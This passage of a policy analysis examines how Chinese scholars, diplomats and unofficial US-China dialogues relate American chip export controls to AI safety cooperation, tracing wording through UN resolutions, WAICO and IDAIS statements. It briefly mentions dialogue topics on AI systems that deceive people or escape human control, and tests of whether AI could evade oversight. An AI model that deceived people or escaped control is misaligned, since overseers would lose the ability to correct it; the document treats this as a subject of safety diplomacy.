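None of these authors says that safety cooperation should wait until Washington lifts the controls. They differ in what they want from Washington and in what they think the two countries can do while the controls remain.

| Author | Change wanted from Washington | Work proposed under present conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fu, February 2025 | An end to efforts to block Chinese technology, by implication | Nothing specific |
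| Chen and Chen, August 2025 | Selective safeguards in place of broad restrictions | Shared standards and outside audits |
| Xiao, May 2026 | A "shift in mindset" | Communication about incidents, joint discussion of safety testing |
| Sun Chenghao, May 2026 | None | Risk classification, wider support for human control of nuclear weapons |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, May 2026 | Fair market access for chips | Dialogue on misuse by terrorists and criminals |
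| Xiao, September 2026 | No new restrictions just before a dialogue | Emergency contacts, a joint technical working group |

After the first government talks on AI between the US and China in 2024, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that Washington's restrictions reflected its suspicion of Chinese AI, but that China still hoped to cooperate, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*.

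Xiao did not threaten retaliation, but an American negotiator could still read her request for a pause as a warning. Her argument that progress depends on confidence, and that new sanctions damage it, may suggest that Beijing will respond to new sanctions by holding back in the talks. Washington's remote-access rule in November came very close to the timing she had advised against, yet by Bessent's account the two leaders still reached an understanding on military AI. This is weak evidence that Beijing would keep cooperating after new sanctions, because agreeing on a principle doesn't require either side to reveal anything about its models.

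### Must the controls go first?

If Xiao is right that Beijing can't tell a sincere American safety proposal from a disguised attempt to slow China down, Washington could try to look less hostile, perhaps by easing the controls. It could also design a proposal that China would lose little by accepting, even if the worst suspicions were true.

An emergency contact for AI incidents is a proposal of the second kind. China could answer a call about a runaway system without explaining how it trains its own models or agreeing to build fewer of them. Xiao's March list is mostly such measures, including exchanges of information about system failures, basic principles for high-risk uses and crisis channels. She says they are meant "not to establish trust" but to make miscalculation less likely. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she urges both countries to manage risks separately from their competition over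 capabilities, and to engage "even in the absence of trust".

A joint limit on the size of training runs would be different because it could lock in an American lead, and China might not be able to check whether American companies were obeying it. A suspicious government has good reason to ask for more before signing such a limit, possibly including an easing of the chip controls. The trust argument therefore gives some support to "controls first" for ambitious agreements, but very little for the narrow work most of these scholars propose.

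Even for ambitious agreements, easing the controls might not be enough. Xiao also blames alliances, sanctions and talk of an AI race, all of which could continue after Washington relaxed its chip rules. Washington has changed those rules so often since 2022 that Beijing could not count on a relaxation to last. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao cites Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as a precedent. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout that period, so her example suggests that rivals can reach serious agreements while such controls remain.

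Safeguards would not remove every reason for suspicion, because a proposal can be sincerely meant to improve safety and still protect the American lead. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance points out that Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". A Chinese negotiator who believes him needs to know whether a proposed rule would restrict China more than the United States. Equal obligations that both sides can check would address that concern more directly than a shipment of chips.

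Washington similarly struggles to judge Beijing's motives. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expect Beijing to use engagement as "performative cover" for raising objections to export controls. An American official who expects this can't easily tell a scholar's honest claim about obstacles from a bid for chips. Proposals worth adopting even with the controls in place, like most of Xiao's, are less open to this suspicion.

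### How far do these scholars speak for Beijing?

Western readers often treat essays like these as signals from China. MIRI, for example, included a 2025 article by Xiao in its compilation of promising signs on AI governance. These readers have some grounds for doing so, since Fu spent much of her career in the foreign ministry and her colleagues sometimes repeat its language. The introduction to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) repeated Guo Jiakun's 19 May statement on the AI dialogue almost word for word, including the phrase "the progress of human civilization". The scholars were following a public line here, so readers learned nothing new about official policy.

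Scholars can also influence the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how a group of internationally connected "policy entrepreneurs" created a Chinese body for discussing the risks of advanced AI with foreigners, in a form that suited domestic politics. When scholars present an idea in an essay, they may therefore still be trying to persuade the government to accept it.

The scholars' differences are a reason not to treat any one essay as an official message. Within two weeks in May 2026, Sun suggested discussing chips outside the AI dialogue and the Fudan researchers made them a test of sincerity within it, and these can't both be Beijing's negotiating position. Xiao's public criticism of Beijing for having no clear agenda also reads more like her own opinion than a message from a ministry. Scholars also do not have to mention the controls, and Xiao Junyong (2026) did not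 when calling for joint safety work in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review.

There are also fewer independent voices than essays. Fu, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao all come from one Tsinghua centre, and Xiao has hosted the Fudan centre's secretary-general on Tsinghua CISS's podcast. They also write partly for foreign readers. Fu's speech appeared in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, according to the Tsinghua centre's Chinese introduction to it, and Xiao's September article appeared in the American magazine Foreign Policy, according to the article's Chinese edition. Their advice in Chinese or in private may differ from what they tell these readers.

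The essays are better evidence of which arguments a well-connected Chinese scholar can make in public than of what Beijing will demand. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in October that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

At the September summit in Washington, China's official practice was closer to Sun's advice than to the Fudan test. Its foreign ministry announced eight results, including the AI dialogue, without mentioning export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Chan attributed this to China's growing confidence that it could make its own chips, a reason unrelated to protecting the safety talks.

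## How does wording on access and sanctions enter UN and other intergovernmental texts?

Chinese diplomats also write their objections to US restrictions into documents meant for many governments, and the wording is milder when those governments have to agree to it. In October 2023, China opposed "unilateral coercive measures" in its own statement. In July 2024, it sponsored a UN resolution that called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The United States co-sponsored the resolution, and on the day it passed, China's ambassador used that phrase to criticise the United States.

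### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a two-page statement of Chinese policy. Five days later Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document, and it became A/78/565. Circulation involves no vote, so the document number doesn't mean the UN endorsed the text.

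The Initiative, which Zhang (2023) transmitted in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, addresses access and sanctions in a single paragraph about equality. It states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI, and "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". UN diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and trade restrictions imposed without UN authority. The General Assembly regularly condemns such measures in resolutions that the United States and its allies vote against. The Initiative doesn't mention the United States or chips, but the US chip controls were the obvious target.

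Here China complains about the restrictions and says they hinder development. It addresses safety in a separate paragraph, calling for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that "always remains under human control". It does not ask anyone to lift restrictions before that work begins.

The Initiative's wording was probably a response to US chip controls in general, not to the update of October 2023, in which Washington tightened its chip thresholds a day before the Initiative came out. Governments usually prepare such texts well in advance of a summit, and Chinese diplomats had used similar language before. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, traces it to a foreign ministry position paper of November 2022, which denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development" a month after the first broad US chip controls. In July 2023, Zhang told the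 Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to secure its technological hegemony. Huang attaches more importance to the date of the British AI Safety Summit, two weeks after the Initiative, than to that of the October update.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at that summit, as did the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The Declaration does not mention sanctions or export controls, so China was willing to join a text on AI safety without its sanctions wording, only weeks after Washington had tightened the controls. But the Declaration required little of its signatories, so China's signature doesn't show what it would want in return for a more demanding agreement.

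### From an American resolution to a Chinese one

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the work on the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), whose title contains the phrase American diplomats wanted to establish, "safe, secure and trustworthy". China was among the 123 co-sponsors but joined only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

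The American text already addressed access. In it, the Assembly resolved to bridge "artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital divides between and within countries", according to a UN press release. China's resolution repeats this commitment almost word for word in its first operative paragraph. Wording about unequal access is therefore not in itself a sign of Chinese influence.

China's draft resolution on AI went through four rounds of consultations with member states, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311. Razdan reported in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

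The final text, UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), covers much of the same ground as the Initiative but is more cautious:

- **Equality.** The Initiative's "equal rights" to develop and use AI became "equal opportunities", which countries should enjoy "while respecting intellectual property rights".
- **Technology transfer.** The Assembly encourages transfers "on mutually agreed terms", so a government or company can decline to hand anything over.
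- **Open source.** China had called for making AI available to the public under open-source terms. The Assembly notes the benefits of open models and their "potential risks".
- **Military use.** The resolution covers only the non-military domain. Washington justifies its chip controls mainly by China's military use of AI, so an American diplomat could say that the resolution does not concern them.
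- **Sanctions.** The term "unilateral coercive measures" does not appear. Instead, the Assembly asks the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems.

That last sentence combines Chinese and American vocabulary. A Chinese diplomat can use it to argue that chip controls discriminate against Chinese companies, and an American diplomat can use it to argue that China shuts out foreign technology services. ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Huang's column, pointed out that China called for open-source AI soon after its internet regulator blocked Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models.

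A line in the preamble is closer to the sanctions language: the Assembly warns that AI's development and "global cooperation" could suffer from "actions inconsistent with international law" and with the UN Charter. Unlike most of the official Chinese statements, this line describes an obstacle to cooperation itself. It resembles a passage in the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which the resolution reaffirms in its opening lines. That passage urges countries to refrain from unilateral economic measures that are inconsistent with international law and the Charter.

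The United States could accept the line because it considers its export controls lawful, while China can cite it because it says those controls are unlawful. The line is probably connected with sanctions, but it could also refer to cyberattacks or other unlawful acts.

Washington's reasons for co-sponsoring have to be inferred. China had supported the American resolution in March, and refusing to support China's in return would have put the United States at odds with many developing countries over a text about helping them. China's resolution also required little of the United States, since it was non-binding and, in Bloomberg's judgement, "largely symbolic". Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as China's UN ambassador, thanked the United States for its "positive role".

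Comparing the final text with the Initiative cannot show who softened the wording. American negotiators may have insisted on the change, or China's diplomats may have left out the term "unilateral coercive measures" from the start because they knew it would lose American support and probably force a vote.

### What Fu Cong told reporters

On the day the UN adopted the resolution without a vote, Fu spoke to reporters about a different American measure, a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he said, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, and he called on Washington to lift them.

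He then connected the rule to the new resolution. He said the US actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to Arab News' *China says US targeting of AI not helpful to healthy development* (2024). He also argued that the rule would "divide the world" over AI standards and "the rules governing the AI".

Fu's remarks are sometimes useful to people who argue that China links chips to AI governance, but he was discussing investment, not chip exports. The investment rule and the chip controls are part of the same American effort to slow China's progress in AI, and Fu would presumably have applied his argument to both.

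His remark about divided rules is an obstacle claim about governance, so it goes a step further than the commerce ministry's usual protests about supply chains. In the same appearance, he said that China looked forward to "intensifying our cooperation with the United States" on AI, and he did not make this conditional on what happened to the investment rule.

### How a national position becomes a shared phrase

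The path from the Initiative to Fu's remarks has several steps:

1. Beijing states its position in a national text, where it needs nobody's agreement and can oppose "unilateral coercive measures" outright.
2. It drafts a resolution on a subject that most countries support, here capacity-building, and uses a phrase general enough for the United States to accept.
3. Governments co-sponsor the resolution for their own reasons, without having to agree on what the phrase means.
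4. China's ambassador applies the phrase to an American measure, and can now cite a UN text that Washington itself supported.
5. Chinese officials and state media present the resolution as support for the original position. Xinhua, for example, wrote that it "fully embodies the core principles" of the Initiative.

The last step is overstated. More than 140 governments supported the resolution, but it does not contain the Initiative's sentence on coercive measures, so their support did not extend to that sentence. Co-sponsoring the resolution did not mean agreeing to Fu's interpretation either, and the United States plainly did not agree to it.

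Other governments do this too. They often settle on wording that each can interpret in its own way, and the American resolution also gave Washington a phrase to use later. As a result, a reader who sees "non-discriminatory" in a UN text on AI can't tell from the word alone whether it refers to chip controls.

Small changes in reporting can make such a phrase sound more pointed. Razdan, in the South China Morning Post, quoted the resolution as calling for a "free, open, inclusive" environment. The actual word is "fair", and "free" would have been a more direct criticism of trade restrictions.

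### How the phrase changed after July 2024

Foreign Minister Wang Yi broadened the phrase that September by dropping the word "business". At a UN meeting that China hosted with Zambia, he called for "an open, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", as translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*. The new wording could cover chips, research and talent, not only how governments treat companies. Wang also moved the phrase closer to China's case against the controls by saying in the same passage that countries should stay connected "without decoupling" and that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony".

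Wang's remarks on the scope of AI governance matter more for safety cooperation. He said that governance includes ethics, security, standards and capacity-building, and that countries should advance all of them together because "selective or imbalanced approaches" are neither desirable nor feasible. This linkage suggests that Beijing does not want international work on AI to address safety and leave out development. But Wang tied safety to help for developing countries, which Washington could provide without selling chips to China.

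At the same meeting, China announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan that called for full implementation of resolution 78/311. China offered to build joint laboratories, share its methods for testing AI systems, and hold ten workshops by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. It also called for joint assessment of AI risks. It attached no conditions about sanctions to these offers.

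The wording on safety has changed much less than the wording on sanctions. In the Initiative, China wanted AI to be more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) was issued at the city's annual AI conference, three days after the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311. It lists safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, which are almost certainly the same four Chinese terms translated differently. The first, *ānquán*, became "secure" in one text and "safety" in the other. Huang thought "security" in the Initiative could signal a more practical approach to policy, but the return of "safety" in Shanghai suggests that the translation may not have meant much.

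China published a longer programme at the same conference a year later, on the day Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with the idea that AI can be an "international public good". Public goods are meant to be open to everyone, so China can use the term to support wider access without accusing anyone of denying it. In July 2026 the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo presented the Initiative, the Action Plan and capacity-building for poorer countries as parts of one policy (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

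### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal led to a treaty, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in the city. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and several others signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

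Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, summarises the agreement article by article. He lists one of the organisation's purposes as establishing an open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI. This wording is close to Wang's and again omits "business". Other purposes are to make AI technologies and services more accessible and to address AI's risks together. The organisation will deal only with civilian AI. Neither Magliveras' summary of its purposes nor the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement mentions sanctions or coercive measures.

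That is surprising, because China did not need American consent here. Russia, Iran and Cuba have long been under US sanctions and would hardly have objected to stronger wording. China may have preferred milder terms to attract countries that also want good relations with Washington, or to make it easier for the UN to work with the organisation. The softer phrase seems to have become China's normal wording for texts that other governments sign, even when the United States is absent.

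Magliveras also reports a suggestion that the organisation grew out of BRICS and its 2025 statement on AI governance. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. Xi proposed a BRICS study group on AI in August 2023, before he announced the Initiative. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead called the organisation a "natural development" of the Initiative.

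The table gives selected wording from these texts. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases, and a text may also cover subjects that the table does not list for it.

| Text | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Access | "equal rights to develop and use AI" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Sanctions | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
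| Global AI Governance Initiative | Safety | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Access | Policies to help developing countries build AI capacity |
| Bletchley Declaration | Safety | Possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Access | "equal opportunities"; technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
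| Resolution 78/311 | Restrictions | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Resolution 78/311 | Safety | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Safety | Safety, reliability, controllability and fairness |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | Access | "help the Global South truly access AI" |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan | Safety | "joint risk assessment on AI R&D and applications" |
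| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Access | "international public good" |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Access | Wider access to AI technologies and services |
| WAICO agreement | Restrictions | Open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI |
| WAICO agreement | Safety | Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI |

The phrase about a non-discriminatory environment may return to the UN through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the dialogue's terms in August 2025, and it held its first session in July 2026. It is unclear whether that session took up the phrase. WAICO's functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, so its members could bring the phrase to later sessions.

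### Whose interests does the wording serve?

Developing countries have good reasons of their own to want this wording. Most of resolution 78/311 is about poor internet connections, missing skills, money, training and the languages in which AI systems work. Almost all of these problems would remain if the US lifted all its chip controls on China. Correa (2024) interprets the resolution this way in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*. Correa heads the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries. He calls the passages on the business environment and open models a "crucial element" because open models can help those countries use and develop AI. He does not mention US export controls.

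Kazakhstan gave similar reasons for joining WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and a chance to shape international rules, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). Kazakhstan plans data centres with a capacity of up to one gigawatt and wants to host the organisation's regional office. Madiyev did not present these national ambitions as support for China against the United States.

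The wording also helps China argue against the controls. Huang argues that the Initiative lets Beijing win favour with developing countries as a champion of equal access while resisting American efforts to restrict China's chip industry. The best evidence for this is that Fu applied the resolution's language to an American measure within hours of the resolution's adoption, which he would have had little reason to do if China cared only about training programmes in poorer countries.

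The two interests can overlap. A country that wants to build data centres needs advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, and both are among the countries for which the US rule of November 2026 requires chip licences. They signed months before that rule took effect, so it can't explain why they joined, but it gives them their own complaint to express in the same words. American officials who treat all such language as Chinese messaging would misjudge these countries and make China's argument more persuasive to them.

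### Legal force

None of these texts obliges the United States to change its chip controls. The Initiative is a Chinese policy statement. Resolution 78/311 is a recommendation, like almost all General Assembly resolutions that do not concern the UN's own affairs, and its operative paragraphs mostly "encourage" or "call upon" governments to act. China can accuse the United States of ignoring a resolution Washington co-sponsored, but it can't go to court on that basis.

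The WAICO agreement is different because it is a treaty. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has not signed it. It enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it in November 2026, and by then 38 countries counted as founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal page that relays a foreign ministry briefing.

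Magliveras thinks the organisation might eventually adopt binding rules, which the UN would find hard to ignore. For now, the non-discrimination phrase describes a purpose of the organisation and does not create a duty to sell chips to anyone.

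## How does the subject enter unofficial dialogues and their joint statements?

Participants in unofficial dialogues cannot commit their governments, so they can propose things that negotiators would avoid. They tend to bring up chip controls when the agenda covers trade in technology as well as AI. In October 2025, one US-China group issued a document asking both governments to loosen export restrictions and to hold talks on losing control of AI. Neither request depended on the other. Another group, which discusses only AI safety, has issued five joint statements since 2023, and the published texts and summaries contain no complaint about chip controls.

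### The October 2025 agreement

The Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy brings together former officials, academics and business people. Its organisers are the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), a non-profit in New York, and the China-US Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund. At the end of each round the delegations write a consensus agreement, which the organisers share with agencies in both governments, according to NCUSCR. The eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. On 30 October, during the round, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to delay several trade measures.

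The requests for relief are in the opening recommendations and the semiconductor chapter of NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*. The delegates proposed:

- a control system that separates civilian from military items, so that governments define national security narrowly and approve civilian goods faster
- permits for chips whose uses have no national security implications, in place of broad restrictions
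- a joint technical body to clarify licensing criteria and establish "a process for removing companies and technologies from control lists"
- easier US visas for Chinese semiconductor and AI scholars who want to attend conferences.

They did not name any company that should come off the Entity List. But a working removal process would be a real change, because any one US department on the committee can currently block a removal.

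The safety requests are in the chapter on AI. The delegates wanted the two governments to promote "red lines" for AI at the UN and agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. They also called for talks on "interoperable" testing, meaning each country could keep its own standards but use methods whose results the other could understand. Their most ambitious proposal was a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on how people might lose control of AI. They wanted this dialogue to be "not subject to bilateral pressures".

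That phrase suggests keeping the dialogue separate from chip controls. The pressures presumably include disputes over chips and tariffs, so a protected dialogue would continue after a new chip rule, and neither side could use the dialogue to bargain over such a rule. But the delegates did not explain how to protect it, and either government could still stop its experts from attending.

The agreement's first recommendation is that the two countries keep discussing AI safety and other shared concerns "despite major differences". Nothing in the agreement makes safety talks conditional on relief from the chip controls. The delegates expected American restrictions on advanced chips to continue, with some exceptions for chips below the leading edge. They recommended safety talks anyway, so they must have thought such talks were possible under the controls.

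The conclusion comes closest to setting a condition when it calls rebuilding trust the "primary prerequisite" for ending the current uncertainty. Xiao Qian, one of the Chinese delegates, makes a similar argument in her essays. But the passage in the conclusion is about the separation of the two technology sectors. It does not say that safety talks require trust first, or that trust requires easing the controls.

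The agreement records a link between chips and rare earths, the metals whose export China began to license in 2025. Chinese participants described the licensing as a reciprocal response to American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Because they were evidently willing to link the two measures openly, the absence of any similar statement about safety is more significant.

### What each delegation had to gain

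The Chinese delegation had sixteen members, several of whom had a professional interest in seeing US restrictions eased. Wang Junjie is executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Li Wei is an executive at NSIG, a group that makes the silicon wafers used to build chips, and chairs two wafer companies. Firms like these would benefit from easier access to foreign equipment and a way to get off the control lists, although the controls also push Chinese chipmakers to buy from them rather than foreign suppliers. Cai Yimao, dean of the School of Integrated Circuits at Peking University, works in a field where visa refusals keep researchers from attending conferences.

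Three other Chinese delegates, Xiao Qian, Liang Zheng and Gong Ke, work on AI policy. Liang directs a research centre on AI governance at Tsinghua, and Gong heads an institute on AI strategy. None of the three was on the delegation lists for 2023 or 2024, and neither of those rounds produced a call for talks on loss of control. Their arrival may explain the new proposal, though the delegates attributed its urgency to rapid progress in AI, particularly in agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

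Many of the eight Americans also had business reasons to favour relief. Naomi Wilson works for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Paul Triolo leads work on Chinese technology at a consultancy, DGA Albright Stonebridge Group. Two delegates were investors and one was an executive at the insurer Chubb. Companies that sell to China or invest there can lose money from broad export controls and from Chinese retaliation. The delegation's leader, Dennis Blair, however, was a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence.

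The lists give people's employers but do not record what anyone argued. Still, given who attended, American business may have wanted some of the relief requested in the joint texts, so not every such request should be treated as a Chinese demand that the Americans conceded. Neither delegation included anyone from a leading AI laboratory, so most of the people needed for the proposed dialogue on loss of control were not there to say whether they would join it.

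### How the wording changed between rounds

This group discussed chips before it turned to AI. Its fifth round, held online in December 2022 and February 2023, focused on data services and semiconductors, according to NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023). The US had introduced its first broad chip controls a few months earlier.

AI was a main subject by the sixth round, held in Suzhou in December 2023, and that round produced the most explicit link between AI cooperation and chip controls. In NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024), "the Chinese side" said it believed that "the most fruitful level of cooperation" on AI would also require agreements on related issues, including cross-border data flows and the scope of US export restrictions on advanced GPUs, the chips used to train large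 models.

The word "require" applies only to the most fruitful level of cooperation, so the sentence does not set a condition for cooperation in general. Besides safety, the delegates wanted companies from the two countries to develop AI together for healthcare, climate research and ordinary business, which is difficult if one partner can't buy the chips. The sentence is therefore best classed as an obstacle claim, mostly about commercial work. Members of both delegations wanted government talks on AI to begin before the next international safety summit in May 2024, and they did not ask for an agreement on chips first.

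The joint recommendations from Suzhou cover chips and safety in consecutive items. The delegates proposed "green lanes", or approved areas in which Chinese and American companies could cooperate, and under this heading advised both countries to avoid restricting exports of AI chips on national security grounds. In the next item, they asked both countries to agree on ways to review AI models for unacceptable risks. The two items belong to a list of five, and neither is conditional on the other, though a sceptical American official might read them as an exchange of chips for safety reviews. The advice on chips may also apply only to the green lanes.

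In the Suzhou agreement, each side could also put on record, under its own name, grievances that the other would not accept. The Americans complained that China published little about its semiconductor policy, and the Chinese answered that mistrust and the growing number of sanctions were partly to blame. In another passage, the American team alone called on China to stop preventing foreign business people from leaving the country.

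The sentence about what AI cooperation would "require" did not reappear in the seventh round, held in Washington in October 2024. NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists each side's complaints in a separate paragraph. The paragraph for the Chinese side covers the chip controls, the growing Entity List and limits on talent exchanges. In the semiconductor chapter, the delegates jointly advised both governments to consider relaxing controls on advanced chips for civilian use, with controlled access and end-user checks. The 2026 US terms for the H200 have a similar structure, though there is no sign that the dialogue influenced them.

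The 2024 chapter on AI does not mention the chip controls. It suggests that China consider creating an AI safety institute and that the United States support its entry into the international network of such institutes.

Between 2023 and 2025, the wording moved away from linkage, although the dispute over chips continued. The agreements show that Chinese delegates could sign detailed proposals on AI safety without repeating the claim from Suzhou, but three agreements by a changing group of private participants can't establish a trend in Chinese policy.

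### Statements from dialogues confined to safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and governance experts to discuss extreme risks from AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West founded the dialogues with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the meetings with local partners.

CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the first statement in full in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The next two are IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The Shanghai entry below follows the summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the London entry follows Tsinghua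 University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main subject | Nearest wording to chips, access or sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI in general | "Capacity building"; monitoring of large data centres |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross | Registration of models above a compute threshold; market access tied to safety rules; broad access to AI's benefits |
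| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Market access tied to safety rules; chips as a means of verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 (summary) | AI systems that deceive people or escape control | None |
| London, 2026 (summary) | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

The scientists, several of them Chinese, were willing to make market access depend on safety, whereas Chinese officials usually complain that Washington wrongly denies China access to technology. In Beijing the scientists proposed that countries should have access to global markets only if their AI regulations met common safety standards, as judged by an international audit. In Venice they again suggested market access as an incentive to comply. They wanted common standards for every country, however, and did not endorse controls that one country imposes on another.

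In the Venice statement, the scientists suggested that governments might one day use mechanisms built into AI chips to verify what a developer or another state says about its systems. These mechanisms could make an agreement easier to trust, but a Chinese laboratory might not welcome them in chips designed by an American company.

In Venice the scientists also asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as an area of cooperation distinct from their competition over AI capabilities, but did not ask them to end that competition first. Sun Chenghao's later advice to discuss chip exports in separate meetings is similar.

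### What each side raises in the room

Joint statements leave out much of the conversation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) describes some of it first-hand. The writer, who takes part in Track II exchanges, was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety".

By this account, the Chinese side focuses on existing problems, including American chip restrictions, the registration of AI models, content rules, human-like AI companions and copyright in training data. Some Chinese experts also ask why the United States should lead the discussion when it has no basic federal law on AI. The Americans reply that state laws and consumer protection rules already apply.

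American participants mainly want to talk about the most advanced models, catastrophic misuse and loss of control over future agents. They argue that an accident in the United States would soon affect China too. They propose joint work on testing, biosecurity assessments and limits on what agents may do, and say that neither country would have to share its core models. One suggestion the author heard was to build a shutdown switch into the most advanced systems.

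Chip controls can therefore come up in a meeting on AI safety even if they are not on the agenda, because some Chinese participants regard them as part of the subject. An American who defines safety more narrowly may take a remark about them as a change of subject or an opening bid in a negotiation. The delegates in Beijing in 2025 warned of a similar confusion over the Chinese word *ānquán*, which they said doesn't correspond exactly to what Americans mean by AI security.

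Geopolitechs calls lack of trust the biggest obstacle from the Chinese point of view, because many Chinese analysts share Xiao's suspicion of American safety proposals while Washington keeps tightening its chip restrictions. Geopolitechs does not report that anyone refused to discuss safety until the restrictions ended.

The other obstacles on the list would remain even if Washington lifted every chip control. Some Chinese experts fear that foreigners could use joint tests to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and would probably refuse inspection of a model's internal workings. Some analysts worry that a deal between the two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Others doubt that a future American government would keep its predecessor's promises. The account is one person's impression of several closed meetings, so it can't show how often these points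 came up or who made them.

### Should organisers put the controls on the agenda?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, advised organisers on topics in May 2024 but left this question open. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that Chinese and American experts could discuss without teaching a rival how to build more dangerous systems (proliferation) or unintentionally revealing how capable their own country's AI already is.

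They recommended topics that participants can discuss without confidential technical details, such as company safety practices, lessons from national regulation, red lines and how a catastrophe could happen. They preferred to share methods for testing whether an AI system could evade human control. Methods for testing whether it could help build a weapon were riskier to share, because testers often try to bring out the ability they are testing for.

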